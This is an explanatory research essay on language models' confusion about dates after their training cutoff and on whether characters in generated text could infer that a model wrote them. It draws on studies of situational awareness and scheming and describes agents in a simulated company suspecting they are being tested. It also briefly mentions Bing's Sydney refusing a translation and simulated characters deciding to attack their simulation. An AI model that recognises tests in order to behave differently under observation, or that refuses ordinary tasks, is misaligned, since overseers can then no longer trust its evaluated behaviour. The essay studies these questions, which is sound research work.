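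These excerpts are anecdotes that the user chose to illustrate a complaint about one model. Google shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the wording may differ from the original. The final answers were nearly always reasonable. For example, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War. The main problem was the time it spent on elaborate hypotheticals.

A reader who sees only the finished text will therefore seldom find any trace of the confusion, but a trace that does survive could be a very good clue that a model wrote the text. For example, a summary of a town council's latest minutes might call them "a projected scenario for 2026". A careless clerk might put the wrong year on the minutes, but would be unlikely to mistake them for a forecast. The phrase would also suggest that the model's training data ended well before the meeting.

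### Events that a model has no record of

A news event can cause the same trouble as a date. On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later WIRED asked several chatbots about it and reported the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude replied that it had no information about such an event as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

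The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, 15 months before the raid. Its training data would have contained no report of the raid whether or not it took place, so the missing report was no evidence either way. In the formula for missing mentions, $q$ is 0, so the factor $1/(1-q)$ is 1. The capture of a president is unusual enough to justify checking the claim, but its rarity is a poor reason to deny it.

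Two days later, the Tow Center at Columbia University put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the center's article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, concludes that the earlier error came from the decision not to search, since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. This seems right but incomplete, because even without searching, a chatbot can make clear that its answer holds only up to its cutoff, as Claude did before it searched. Perplexity, another chatbot, dated its information to late 2025 but also suggested that the reports were probably misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, which could lead users to distrust accurate news.

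### Where Gemini's disbelief comes from

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced much of this behaviour to the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage of post-training. The team's earlier update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had found that Gemini models with only this stage of post-training behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests, which made fine-tuning a natural place to look.

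The researchers gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model then checked each response for date confusion, defined as doubt, in the model's reasoning or its answer, that the year was really 2026. The score was the share of responses that contained such doubt.

Gemini 3 Flash showed the behaviour, but Olmo 3, a newer relative of the OLMo 2 models in the tense experiments, did not. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, changing only the answers.

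The fine-tuned model doubted the date when it was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the answers from Olmo 3's own training data, which two other models had written. The researchers saw the same pattern when they replaced Gemini's answers with ones by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The base model and the prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the answers. This fits the OLMo 2 experiments, in which the years in the example answers largely determined the declared year.

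Date confusion rose smoothly as the researchers replaced a larger random share of the Olmo answers with Gemini's. The fine-tuned model showed less date confusion than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it had picked up only part of the tendency.

Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for 734 prompts, about 7% of the total. The researchers then tried different combinations of answers for these prompts and the other 9,266.

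| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as with all of Gemini's answers |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts were thus enough to produce the behaviour, and replacing them with Olmo's prevented it. Removing the same prompts hardly reduced it, probably because the model then had few examples of how to respond to a date and generalised from the 9,266 remaining Gemini answers. Olmo's answers provide examples of accepting the date.

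Google DeepMind similarly interprets the behaviour as coming most strongly from the date prompts, but fitting the rest of Gemini's answers well enough to return without them. The researchers don't yet know how this happens. The model may infer from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it should be, including how that assistant treats dates. Or the filter may have missed milder doubts, which then grew stronger.

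These are preliminary results from one base model, and they don't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit. It may have learned it from older example answers. An answer written in 2024 was right to treat 2026 as the future, but a model that imitates it in 2026 will be wrong. A Gemini user has suggested that the habit is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or false claims in a document to take control of a model. A model trained to reject such text might also reject real news. Nobody has published a test of either idea.

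Google's models may not be unusual. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post tried a quick version of the test on three open-weight models. Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. The reader gave no figures, and no comparable test seems to exist for the large commercial models released in summer and autumn 2026.

### What developers tell their models about the date

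Some of this confusion arises because the model isn't given the current date. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer asked whether Gemini receives the date automatically when another program sends it a request. The replies suggested that it doesn't, so the developer has to include the date in the instructions.

Google's prompting guide, which Tabbit's *Google Official Structured Prompting Agent Workflow* reproduces, suggests instructing Gemini 3 Flash to use the current date in its search queries and to "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another line gives the model's cutoff as January 2025.

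An earlier version of the reminder said 2025. A program that still used that version would have been giving the model the wrong year since New Year's Day. Tabbit recommends that the program fill in the year automatically.

From the two lines, a model can work out that at least 11 months have passed since its cutoff. The lines leave out the implications, such as that search results will mention unfamiliar products and office-holders, and that these are probably real. In the Gemini excerpts, the model had the date for at least one of the four questions and still took the news for a simulation. Stating the elapsed time explicitly might therefore help more than giving the date alone, although nobody appears to have compared the two.

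### Better reasoning when the prompt asks for it

Models can draw sensible conclusions from a date after their cutoff when someone asks them to. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves*, Steve Phelps asked three models on May 9, 2026 to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their cutoff, state what they could infer from it, give the evidence and rate their confidence. He tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their public websites, and Claude Opus 4.7 on its website and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

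All the models accepted the date as at least probably correct. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 compared its stated cutoff of January 2026 with the current date and concluded that about four months had passed. On the website, the same model was highly confident that the system prompt gave the date as May 9, but somewhat less confident that the date was true, since a test could use a made-up one. It ranked the date first among the things to verify, because most of its other conclusions depended on it.

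GPT-5.5 listed 40 conclusions, most of them about its own instructions and tools. It also wrote that it could conclude nothing from the conversation about wars, economies or governments. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the time and place in its context that electricity grids and the internet were still working, but wrote that it was relying on a single exchange with one server.

In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 also used its own name as evidence that time had passed since its training. Its reasoning was that the training data could not have included the name of the finished release, so the developer must have released the model since then. This inference applies the ordering $T \le R \le G$ from the model's side, and it works even if the context contains no date. It isn't conclusive, because a developer may choose a name early or mention it in post-training, but it is a better starting point than an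 invented date.

In one case, Claude reasoned well from an outdated fact. The computer was running version 7.0 of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Claude noted that Linux had been at about version 6.13 at its cutoff and concluded, with medium confidence, that version 7 had since come out. It added that the computer might have a custom version and suggested checking the kernel's website. But version 6.13 dates from January 2025, a year before the model's stated cutoff, and several newer versions had come out in between. Claude's effective cutoff for Linux was apparently much earlier than its stated one. The error did little harm because Claude expected things to have changed.

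Phelps published one conversation for each setup and notes that he has no independent proof that the models described their hidden instructions accurately. More importantly, his prompt told the models that the conversation took place after their cutoff, which the parish secretary's request for a summary would not do.

This probably explains why the evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro seems contradictory. In Google DeepMind's tests, it treated the dates of documents as doubtful when it only had to summarise them, and another model acquired the habit from its answers. In Phelps's conversation, it accepted a date more than a year after its reported cutoff. The model could evidently reason from elapsed time, but it didn't reliably do so when the task was about something else.

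## Could a character in generated text infer that a language model is writing it?

Suppose the soldier's letter from 1916 is part of a story, and the model goes on writing. The sergeant picks up the letter and stops at the words "World War I":

> "World War *One*?" said the sergeant. "Who told you there was going to be another?"

The sergeant has noticed a premature reference. He might ask who would number a war before there had been a second one, and conclude that someone living later had made him up. He might even conclude that his author was a language model. Characters in generated text have occasionally come close to this conclusion, but it is hard to tell whether any of them reasoned from a clue, because the training data is full of stories about people who discover that their world is artificial.

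### What it means for a character to notice something

The sergeant is only a character in the text the model is continuing. After a 1916 letter that mentions "World War I", the model gives some probability to words in which somebody remarks on the phrase. If the software picks those words, the sergeant "notices" it. Anything he works out has to come from the model's processing of the context, and it enters the story only by making some words more likely than others.

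*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator (the model plus the procedure that picks each word) from the characters it produces. On their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, but it can play a character who seems to have them. They describe base models and say it is unclear how well the account fits models post-trained with feedback.

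They compare a character to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that only claims to have thought of one makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the answer that reveals the object, it may name a different one. Similarly, before the sergeant speaks, there is no fact about whether he has noticed anything, and in another continuation he may simply hand back the letter. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that users with suitable software can return to an earlier point in a conversation and follow a different branch. It is therefore more useful to ask how often the character becomes suspicious across the continuations of a text, and what makes this more or less common.

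Philosophers disagree about whether such characters can have minds at all. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) opposes the view that they are mere illusions and argues that it can at least be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs that last through a conversation. This section does not depend on who is right. Below, a character "infers" something if a clue changes what the character says in roughly the way it would change a sensible person's conclusions.

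### The Victorian mobile phone

The best-known observation comes from Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who worked at the AI company Conjecture. Alexander (2022) reports in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could write stories whose characters slowly realised that some sort of fiction engine was producing them. This happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake.

In Alexander's example, GPT-3 is writing a story set in Victorian times, and a character takes out a mobile phone. The phone is now part of the context, and the model can't go back and delete it. To predict the next words, the model has to treat the phone as an author's choice, and few authors would put a phone in an ordinary Victorian novel. A phone fits better in a dream sequence or a story about a simulated world. Characters in those stories talk about what is wrong with their surroundings, so GPT-3's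 characters begin to do the same. Once one of them says "simulation", having that word in the context probably makes more such talk likely.

The model only has to find a kind of text that the phone would suit; it doesn't have to recognise the phone as its own mistake. Alexander gives no transcript of the Victorian story, so readers cannot check what the characters said or how often they said it.

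In another of Alexander's examples, the generated text explicitly mentions a language model. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating the same words. Its training data included online discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2, and many of these quoted GPT-2 doing the same thing, so a sentence about language models was a fairly likely continuation after a long repetition. When Janus used GPT-3 to draft a guide to a writing tool, it produced six lines containing only the word "and", followed by "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

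GPT-3's output named the right kind of author but the wrong model. Its training data described GPT-2 in detail but ended before anyone could discuss the finished GPT-3, so a more accurate answer was unlikely. A character who relies on similar evidence will tend to name a predecessor of the model that is writing, which is itself an outdated reference.

### Stories chosen from many branches

The longest story in Alexander's article imitates *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction. In it, a professor explains a kind of magic that makes books with endless possible plots, and describes spirits that are self-aware only on a book's pages. This sounds a lot like GPT-3, but Alexander calls it a "rigged demo" because of how the text was selected. Janus wrote it with Loom, a program that shows several continuations at each point and lets the user choose one. Janus spent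 a long time choosing continuations and picked a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

Somebody who chooses one of four continuations at ten points in a story is selecting from $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible stories. If 2% of continuations mention a simulation, a user who reads 50 of them has a $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, chance of seeing at least one such mention. The story shows that GPT-3 could write such a passage with a person's help, but not that it would often do so alone or that a clue in the story was the cause.

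The professor is also lecturing about a magical book. He never clearly concludes that he is in one.

### When the text contains nothing later than the cutoff

A character can't tell that its knowledge is outdated without something newer to compare it with. Shanahan and his co-authors describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. With no search tool and no way to find the date, it names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. They interpret this as the model playing a well-informed person from 2018, who would sincerely believe that France are the champions.

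A reader in 2023 would see the error at once, but a second character in the same conversation would probably agree that France are the champions, because the same model writes both. To these characters, the end of the training data looks like the present. A character whose knowledge stops in October 2025 has no reason to find it strange that they don't know the news from November, because people living in October 2025 don't know it either.

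There may be one weak exception. People usually remember last week better than a typical week last year, but a model's training data contains relatively little about the final months before its cutoff. A character who listed the news month by month might find that the list became patchier toward the present, whereas a person's list should become fuller. This would require the model to judge its own knowledge well, though, and even GPT-5 did that badly.

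### When the text contains a later date

Suppose a model with training data up to October 2025 writes about a woman on a train. The user has supplied the opening paragraph, in which she picks up a newspaper dated 20 November 2026 and reads about the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. She has never heard of it, and the latest model she remembers is GPT-5.

She can now see the gap, but she can explain it in many ways. The newspaper could be a film prop or a joke, or she could have been ill for a year. In a science fiction story, she could have travelled through time. Assistants have made similar guesses about real news, and a character in a story has even more reason to, since strange things happen in stories.

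In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked an early GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when the text contained no other obvious sign of its date. But the model was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and news of success in the American midterm elections in years without midterms.

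Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believe that the model interpreted text about the future as fiction. If it did, a later date could make characters talk about simulations because the date suggests science fiction and they behave like science fiction characters. This would have little to do with the cutoff.

### When the text already contains a premature reference

The sergeant is in a better position than the woman on the train because his clue doesn't depend on where the model's knowledge ends. The letter has a date and a phrase that doesn't fit it. He doesn't need to know about the Second World War, since a numbered war implies another one.

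The phrase also shows that the author was writing no earlier than about 1939. A mobile phone in a Victorian drawing room would move that earliest date to the late twentieth century.

But the sergeant can accept all this and still suspect a human author. A novelist might have made a mistake or be writing about a time traveller. The sergeant could also look for an explanation inside his own world, such as a soldier who is gloomy about the future.

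Characters in human fiction rarely remark on an author's accidental slips, because an author who noticed a slip would have corrected it. In John Boyne's novel, for example, no one questions a red dye that contains ingredients from a video game. A model that has learned from such novels will therefore often continue a story without having any character mention the error. Characters may remark on a mobile phone in a Victorian story, however, because it is too obvious to look like an accident.

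Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more deliberate version of this silence, in which a model that simulates people could keep them from noticing inconsistencies, since it also determines what they think. They doubt that the model would always do so, because people who overlook obvious problems are less realistic. They also note that characters could become suspicious without seeing any inconsistency. If a company consulted a simulated Bill Gates on its business decisions, he might guess from the questions that he was being simulated.

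Newer models are unlikely to give a Victorian a phone, so their characters have fewer obvious clues. The remaining clues are more like the economic analyst citing a statistic a few days before its release. The model may be able to spot such an error after making it. In the Chronologic tests, reasoning models could usually pick a genuine historical passage over their own flawed imitation, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising a fake is generally easier than producing a perfect one. But an ordinary character would have no reason to know the release schedule, and a believable sergeant wouldn't mention it.

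### From a mistaken author to a language model

Even if a character concludes that somebody made a mistake after 1939, that falls far short of showing that a language model trained in about 2025 is writing. The character would also need evidence that fits a model better than a person.

One possible clue is that the character's knowledge stops at the same point in every field. Somebody who doesn't follow technology may not have heard of GPT-6.2 Astra but will know who won the last election. If the woman on the train finds that she knows nothing about politics, sport, prices or her own town after October 2025, lack of interest doesn't explain this well.

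A coma would explain the woman's outdated knowledge just as well. A single sharp cutoff even fits a coma better than it fits most models, whose knowledge fades at different times in different subjects. But a coma can't explain the breadth of her knowledge. If she could name the coach of a minor Croatian football club and explain the filing rules for small companies in Ohio, and both kinds of knowledge faded around the same year, a language model would start to look like the better explanation.

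However, the model would have to write her that way. If she is a nurse in the story, a good continuation gives her a nurse's knowledge, so a more convincing character has less of this evidence.

She would also need to know that language models have cutoffs and what kind of errors they make. The repeated-sentence example worked because GPT-3's training data already included descriptions of repetition as a symptom of GPT-2. The data contained much less about models that mistake the year. A model trained in 2026 can learn from years of articles about chatbots that insist on the wrong date, so its characters have a better chance of recognising that error.

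Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictive model should also be more ready to attribute a text to an AI if it was written later, because AI systems will have written a larger share of what is online. High quality can suggest an AI author too. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was probably the work of excellent human players, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly the work of a computer.

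For the sergeant, the most recent thing the text mentions therefore matters more than the date at the top. The phrase "World War I" could come from any author writing since about 1939, and most authors who have written about the war since then were human. If the soldier had also mentioned ChatGPT, the text would have to date from after November 2022, when a machine could realistically have written it.

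Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue an article called "The future of AI", and it ended the article by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The bland text may have made an AI author seem more likely by the end, but they also suggest that a credit at the bottom of an article might itself be typical of AI authors. The model had also been trained with human feedback, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

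Even a character who infers that a language model is writing her will have trouble working out when the text was written. A reference to something later than the story's setting gives only the earliest possible date. The woman on the train can estimate the model's cutoff from the point where her knowledge fades, but models tend to place their own cutoffs too early, and their training data mostly describes older models. She should probably guess a later cutoff than her memory suggests and a newer model than any she can name.

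### Knowing about language models without knowing that one is writing

General knowledge about language models may not be enough for a character to infer that one is writing it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes general information about the world from self-locating information, which is about the model's own place in it. Training data contains plenty of text about how companies build language models. He argues that it is less clear how much a model learns from this about its own situation, or whether learning to predict the next word gives it any concept of itself. When GPT-4 answers "I'm GPT-4", it may have learned the sentence only as the right response to a certain kind of question.

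Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, explain the difference with an example in which Brad Pitt reads a newspaper story about himself without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. He learns some facts about Brad Pitt, but he can't use them to decide what to do because he doesn't know they apply to him.

Telling the model directly doesn't necessarily help. In a footnote, Carlsmith tells any model trying to predict his sentence that it is in training at OpenAI. He made up the details, and adds that it could just as well be Google. If the sentence ends up in a model's training data, it is unclear what the model should conclude.

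In a story, the inference is also complicated by the word "I", which refers to the character. The magic professor can describe something very like GPT-3 in a lecture, just as the man can read aloud from the newspaper. For the sergeant to draw the right conclusion, the model has to connect what it has learned about generated text with the text it is producing now, and then have someone who has never seen a computer express that connection.

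Carlsmith nevertheless expects some advanced systems to have much self-locating knowledge unless developers try to prevent it. A personal assistant works better if it knows what time it is, who it is working for and what it can do. He is also wary of dismissing a statement such as "I'm GPT-4" as memorised if the model uses it sensibly in many situations. This is a good argument about assistants, which are the characters that developers train models to play, but it gives less reason to expect such knowledge in a sergeant who appears for half a page.

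*Situational awareness in Large Language Models* also recommends asking about a particular character instead of the base model. One of its examples is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney refused to translate a text after a web search revealed that the text was about Sydney. The post argues that the model could produce this apparent self-knowledge just by matching the name in the search results with the name it was using and then continuing as an upset teenager might.

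Post-trained models may also have a clue to their own writing that is unrelated to dates. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty about the next word as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference. The effect remained when the researchers told the post-trained models to write as a pirate or a scientist, so it might also occur when a model writes as a sergeant.

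This doesn't mean the pirate knows who is writing him. The models also did well when asked directly whether someone else had inserted text into their answers, but G. and Lindsey found that a different mechanism produced these responses. A model could therefore process its own text differently without any character mentioning it.

### A test of inference against imitation

Characters may talk about simulations simply because characters in such stories usually do. Chakrabarti (2023) suggests this in *Situational awareness example*, after trying to produce such talk on purpose at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. He points to films such as *The Matrix* and to the philosophical argument that we may be living in a simulation. Mentioning *The Matrix* or simulations in the prompt was an easy way to get characters to say they were simulated.

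One of Chakrabarti's prompts used Trurl and Klapaucius, two characters from Stanisław Lem's science fiction, and began with Trurl announcing that they were simulated. In one continuation, they decided to attack the simulation. The prompt had already told the characters they were simulated, so they did not have to infer it. When characters raised the idea themselves, they tended to drop it without acting on it. Chakrabarti calls his findings "weak hunches" and declines to call the trials experiments.

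A proper test would keep the genre the same and change only the clue. The model could continue several versions of the sergeant's story, all written as ordinary war fiction, in which another soldier asks, "Who do you suppose wrote this, and when?" Researchers would then count how often the characters suspected an outside author or a machine, and record any date they gave.

| Change to the story | Expected result if characters imitate a genre | Expected result if characters use the clue |
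|---|---|---|
| Remove "World War I" | Less suspicion if the phrase had made the story seem like science fiction | Less suspicion, and no reason to suggest a later date |
| Replace it with an oddity unrelated to time, such as a sergeant with two shadows | About as much talk of dreams and simulations | Perhaps some suspicion, but no particular date |
| Replace it with a mention of ChatGPT | No consistent change in the date | A date after November 2022, and more suspicion of a machine |
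| Keep the phrase but write the story as science fiction | More suspicion | Little change in the date |

The dates the characters guess are more informative than the amount of suspicion they express. In Janus's explanation, the Victorian phone itself makes the story seem like science fiction, so removing it would reduce talk of simulations even if the characters were only imitating a genre. Imitation alone would be a much weaker explanation for a character's guess moving from 1939 to 2022 when the clue changes.

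The researchers would have to count every continuation, including the uneventful ones. If suspicion appeared in 2% of the stories without a clue and 6% of the stories with one, 1,000 continuations of each would give about 20 cases against 60, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 of each, they would expect one case against three, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

They could also keep the story the same and change the model. If the woman on the train really relies on where her knowledge ends, she should give an earlier date if a model with a 2023 cutoff writes her than if one with a 2025 cutoff does. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, would be a useful comparison. Its characters could suspect a dream or a human author, but almost nothing in its training data would lead them to suspect a language model. Every model should get the same human-written opening,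 because post-trained models process their own writing differently from other text.

When a character guesses right about "World War I", the model might be copying a story with the same joke. The researchers could reduce this risk with obscure clues. For example, a clerk in a story set on January 8, 2015 might quote the American unemployment figures for December, which came out a day later. If another character noticed the discrepancy and gave a sensible earliest date for the author, it would be hard to explain the inference as a memory of an existing story.

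A search found no published experiment of this kind, but part of a method for scoring the answers exists. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents working in a simulated company, used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents' remarks about their situation. It counted a remark as a sign of awareness if the agent seriously considered that the company or the people in it were artificial, but not if the agent only suspected that a colleague was testing it. One agent observed that time moved very slowly between its actions, which is a kind of temporal clue. Another noticed an odd detail and wrote that it could mean something was wrong or could "just be a scenario-writing quirk". Researchers would have to rerun the same scenario without that detail to find out whether it caused the suspicion.
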